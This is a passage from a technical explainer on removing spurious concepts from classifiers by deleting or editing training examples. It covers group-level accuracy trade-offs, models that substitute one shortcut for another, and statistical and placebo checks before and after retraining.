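| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All faces | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The average fell by only 1 point, but the smallest group gained 26 points and people who wore both lost 11. Hiding identity words such as "gay" had a similar effect in a test on toxic comments. Among comments containing that word, accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless ones and fell by 40 on toxic ones. A moderation system with this change would flag fewer of gay people's ordinary comments, but it would also miss much of the abuse aimed at them. Khani and Liang attribute part of the accuracy loss on this dataset to the labels, since some annotators had marked harmless mentions as toxic.

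These results are about removing features, and they apply only partly to deleting examples. Removing a feature keeps every training example and its core features, while deleting examples removes core information and leaves the spurious feature in place, so the model may keep using it. If deletion does stop the model from using the concept, the groups that the concept had been helping can lose accuracy, much as they did here. Deletion can add to this loss by shrinking the training set. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, the accuracy gap between networks with and without the spurious feature narrowed as the training set grew. The balancing experiments by Joshi and colleagues apply more directly because they balanced their data by deleting examples.

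Khani and Liang recovered most of the lost average accuracy by having the original network label 50,000 extra faces, then adding those faces to the training data for a network without the earrings feature. Average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.2%, and accuracy on people with only earrings stayed at about 59%. Wu and colleagues drew a different lesson from the same work and balanced concepts by adding images instead of removing anything.

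### Pruning that ignores groups

Engineers also prune datasets to save computing time, without targeting any concept. Vysogorets and colleagues measured how this affects individual classes. One method they tested ranks images by how much the model's confidence in the correct class fluctuates during training. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it gave one network arguably the best average accuracy of all the methods tested. But when it kept 10% of the images, it removed some classes entirely. It tended to prune most heavily in the classes where the network was already least accurate. Losing a few of the 100 classes has little effect on average accuracy.

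Their theory explains why it matters which examples are deleted, as well as how many from each class. If two equally large classes lie on a line, with averages of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, the boundary with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide class. Randomly deleting half of the narrow class moves the boundary so that both error rates become 9.1%.

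Deleting the most typical examples, those closest to each class's average, also removes more of the narrow class, so the class counts look better, but the boundary hardly moves. The deleted examples were far from the boundary and had little influence on it, whereas random deletion also thins out the examples near it. Deleting by rank can therefore fix the group counts without fixing the classifier. Vysogorets and colleagues propose setting a quota for each class from its error rate and deleting at random within the class. Their groups are mostly classes, but the argument applies equally to groups defined by a label and a concept.

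### When the model finds another route

A retrained model can replace the deleted concept with something related to it. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) studied models that first score an image for hundreds of named concepts, such as "a stove", and then predict the activity shown from those scores. The study measured how much more the predictions revealed about a person's gender than equally accurate predictions with random errors would. For the original model, the excess was 8.19 percentage points.

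Tong and colleagues had a language model pick out the 46 concepts most associated with gender, then removed them and retrained the classifier, which became no fairer. They suspect that it had learned to infer gender from the remaining concepts. That is plausible, because a classifier trained to predict gender from the concept scores had relied on "a necktie" and "a blouse" but also on "clay" and "a mat". When they kept the original model and set the same 46 scores to zero at test time, the excess fell by 0.3 points and accuracy by about 0.6. The difference between the two procedures is small, so it is only weak evidence that the retrained model replaced the missing concepts with others. But deletion always involves retraining, so a network that no longer sees photographs of men in neckties may learn to use short hair instead.

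The replacement can also be an unrelated shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) created the UrbanCars dataset to test for this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. A car's body type matches its background 95% of the time and, independently, matches a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, 95% of the time. They compared many debiasing methods, including group subsampling, and found that those that reduced reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on the other.

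Two mechanisms can produce this pattern. In the first, the model actually relies more on the remaining shortcut. Khani and Liang give an example in which a linear model puts a weight of 2/3 on each of two spurious features. Removing one feature raises the weight on the other to 1, because the model still has to fit the same labels.

In the second mechanism, reliance on the remaining shortcut doesn't change at all. Alavi treats each feature as adding to the score for the correct label when it points the right way and subtracting when it misleads. In his two-concept version of Waterbirds, the estimated strengths were 4.4 for the background and 2.6 for the watermark. If the bird itself had a strength of 3 (an invented value), making the network ignore the watermark would change the scores as follows, where a positive score means a correct prediction:

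| Image | Original score | Ignoring the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Both concepts match the label | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| Only the background misleads | 1.2 | −1.4 |
| Both mislead | −4.0 | −1.4 |

The third row goes from right to wrong because the watermark no longer outweighs the misleading background. The lowest score still rises from −4.0 to −1.4, so a measure that tracks only the worst group improves.

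The real networks behaved this way. Training on images with the watermark randomised lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 85.8%. Randomising both concepts raised it to 98.2%. In a harder test with four shortcuts, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups that lost this kind of accidental support.

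The trade can do more harm than good in practice. In the UrbanCars training set, images where only the background is misleading are 19 times as common as images where both the background and the co-occurring object are misleading (4.75% against 0.25%). If the groups appear in roughly similar proportions in deployment, a modest loss in accuracy on the larger group outweighs a big gain on the smaller one. Li and colleagues therefore report three gaps alongside average accuracy: the drop when only the background is misleading, when only the object is, and when both are.

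Alavi edited images and kept all of them, so his experiments don't measure the extra loss of data from deletion. His theory also assumes that the concepts are independent within each class. In real data they often aren't, and deleting examples for one concept can then create a new correlation for the other, as with food and service in the reviews.

### Checks before deleting anything

The easiest check is to read a random sample of the flagged examples. For each one, a person judges whether it carries the concept, whether the correct label would change if the concept were absent, and whether the recorded label is right. The last judgement is needed to tell debiasing apart from removing labelling errors.

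A sample also gives an upper limit on the share of wrong flags. The *Clopper–Pearson* bound is the largest true share at which finding so few errors would still have a 5% probability. If a sample of *m* examples contains no errors, the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/m)

which is 5.8% for 50 examples and 1.5% for 200. If 8 of 200 examples are wrong, the observed share is 4% and the bound about 7.1%. Among 500 waterbirds marked for deletion, 7.1% would be about 36 images. That could be more than half of the waterbirds on land, so with such a small group it is better to look at every flagged image. The sample must not include examples that someone used to tune the detector. Alavi used samples of 50 to screen edits before training on them. One type of edit turned out to be wrong in all 50 cases, and without this check worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6%.

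The second check tests whether the model uses the concept by inserting it into held-out examples that lack it, or removing it from examples that have it. Measuring the change in the model's raw score is better than counting changed predictions. In a test by Alavi with eight shortcuts, changing any one of them rarely flipped a prediction because the other seven outweighed it. A check based on flips found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a check based on scores found all eight.

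Any edit to an image may shift the model's score slightly, so the test needs a placebo that uses the same operation without changing the concept. If the test swaps water for land, the placebo could swap one lake for another. With weaker controls, such as flipping or cropping the image, Alavi's test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos. If replacing a lake with a forest changes the score no more than replacing it with another lake, there is no spurious dependence for the deletion to remove.

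This test works only for concepts that shouldn't affect the label. For the others, Joshi and colleagues suggest testing whether the concept alone is enough to trigger a prediction, using examples that share the concept but have different labels. The result depends heavily on which examples are used. When they tested RoBERTa on sentence pairs with high word overlap in which the second sentence didn't follow from the first, it got 93.6% right on pairs from MultiNLI and 56.2% on pairs from HANS. HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so much of the model's apparent reliance on overlap may have been difficulty with those constructions.

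### Checks after retraining

The first thing to check is accuracy in every group before and after deletion, including groups defined by concepts that the deletion didn't target. For two suspected concepts and two labels, that means eight numbers. A loss is expected in a group where the targeted concept helped the classifier. A loss where a different concept misleads the classifier suggests that the bias has shifted to that concept, and a loss across a whole class suggests that the deletion removed too many of that class's examples.

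Putting the deleted examples back is a more direct test of whether they were confounded. Return them to the training set in two versions, once unchanged and once with the concept edited out, and retrain with the same seeds and number of steps:

| Unchanged examples | Edited examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bias returns, accuracy barely changes | No effect | The examples were confounded and taught little else |
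| Bias returns, accuracy rises | Accuracy rises, bias stays low | They were confounded but also taught something useful |
| Accuracy rises, bias stays low | Accuracy rises, bias stays low | They were not confounded |
| No effect | No effect | They were redundant |

In the second case, keeping the edited examples gives a better training set than deleting them. Returning the examples in batches is more informative than returning them all at once, because a few may not be enough to bring back the shortcut. Editing isn't an option for a concept like negation, since removing "not" would require a new label.

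The last thing to check is the test set, which may have spurious concepts of its own. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, examined four sets of photographs that researchers use to measure gender bias in vision-language models. They trained classifiers to predict a person's gender, using equal numbers of men and women so that random guessing would score 50%. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the picture were 71% to 81% accurate, and those given only the background, with the person blacked out, were 58% to 66% accurate. A model that responds to objects such as handbags would therefore appear to respond to gender on these test sets.

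They then altered the photographs slightly and measured the bias again. If M is the original bias score and M′ the score on the altered images, the sensitivity is

100 × |M − M′| / |M|

Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the bias score of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 20% on average. Slightly blurring the background changed the same model's score on one benchmark by 166%. Changes in lighting, which had little connection with gender in most of the benchmarks, usually had little effect. Some of the large percentages may reflect small original scores, although Hirota and colleagues left out cases where the score was almost zero. They doubt that anyone can build a benchmark in which no such features are connected with gender, so they recommend reporting how sensitive the bias score is to these changes alongside the score itself.

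The same procedure works for a deletion. Suppose Bias@C falls from 12 to 9 points after retraining, but blurring an unrelated part of the test images also changes it by 4 points. The 3-point improvement is too small to credit to the deletion. Even a result that passes this check covers only the concepts that someone tested. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that a model can pass every test for known shortcuts and still not use the features that matter for the task.
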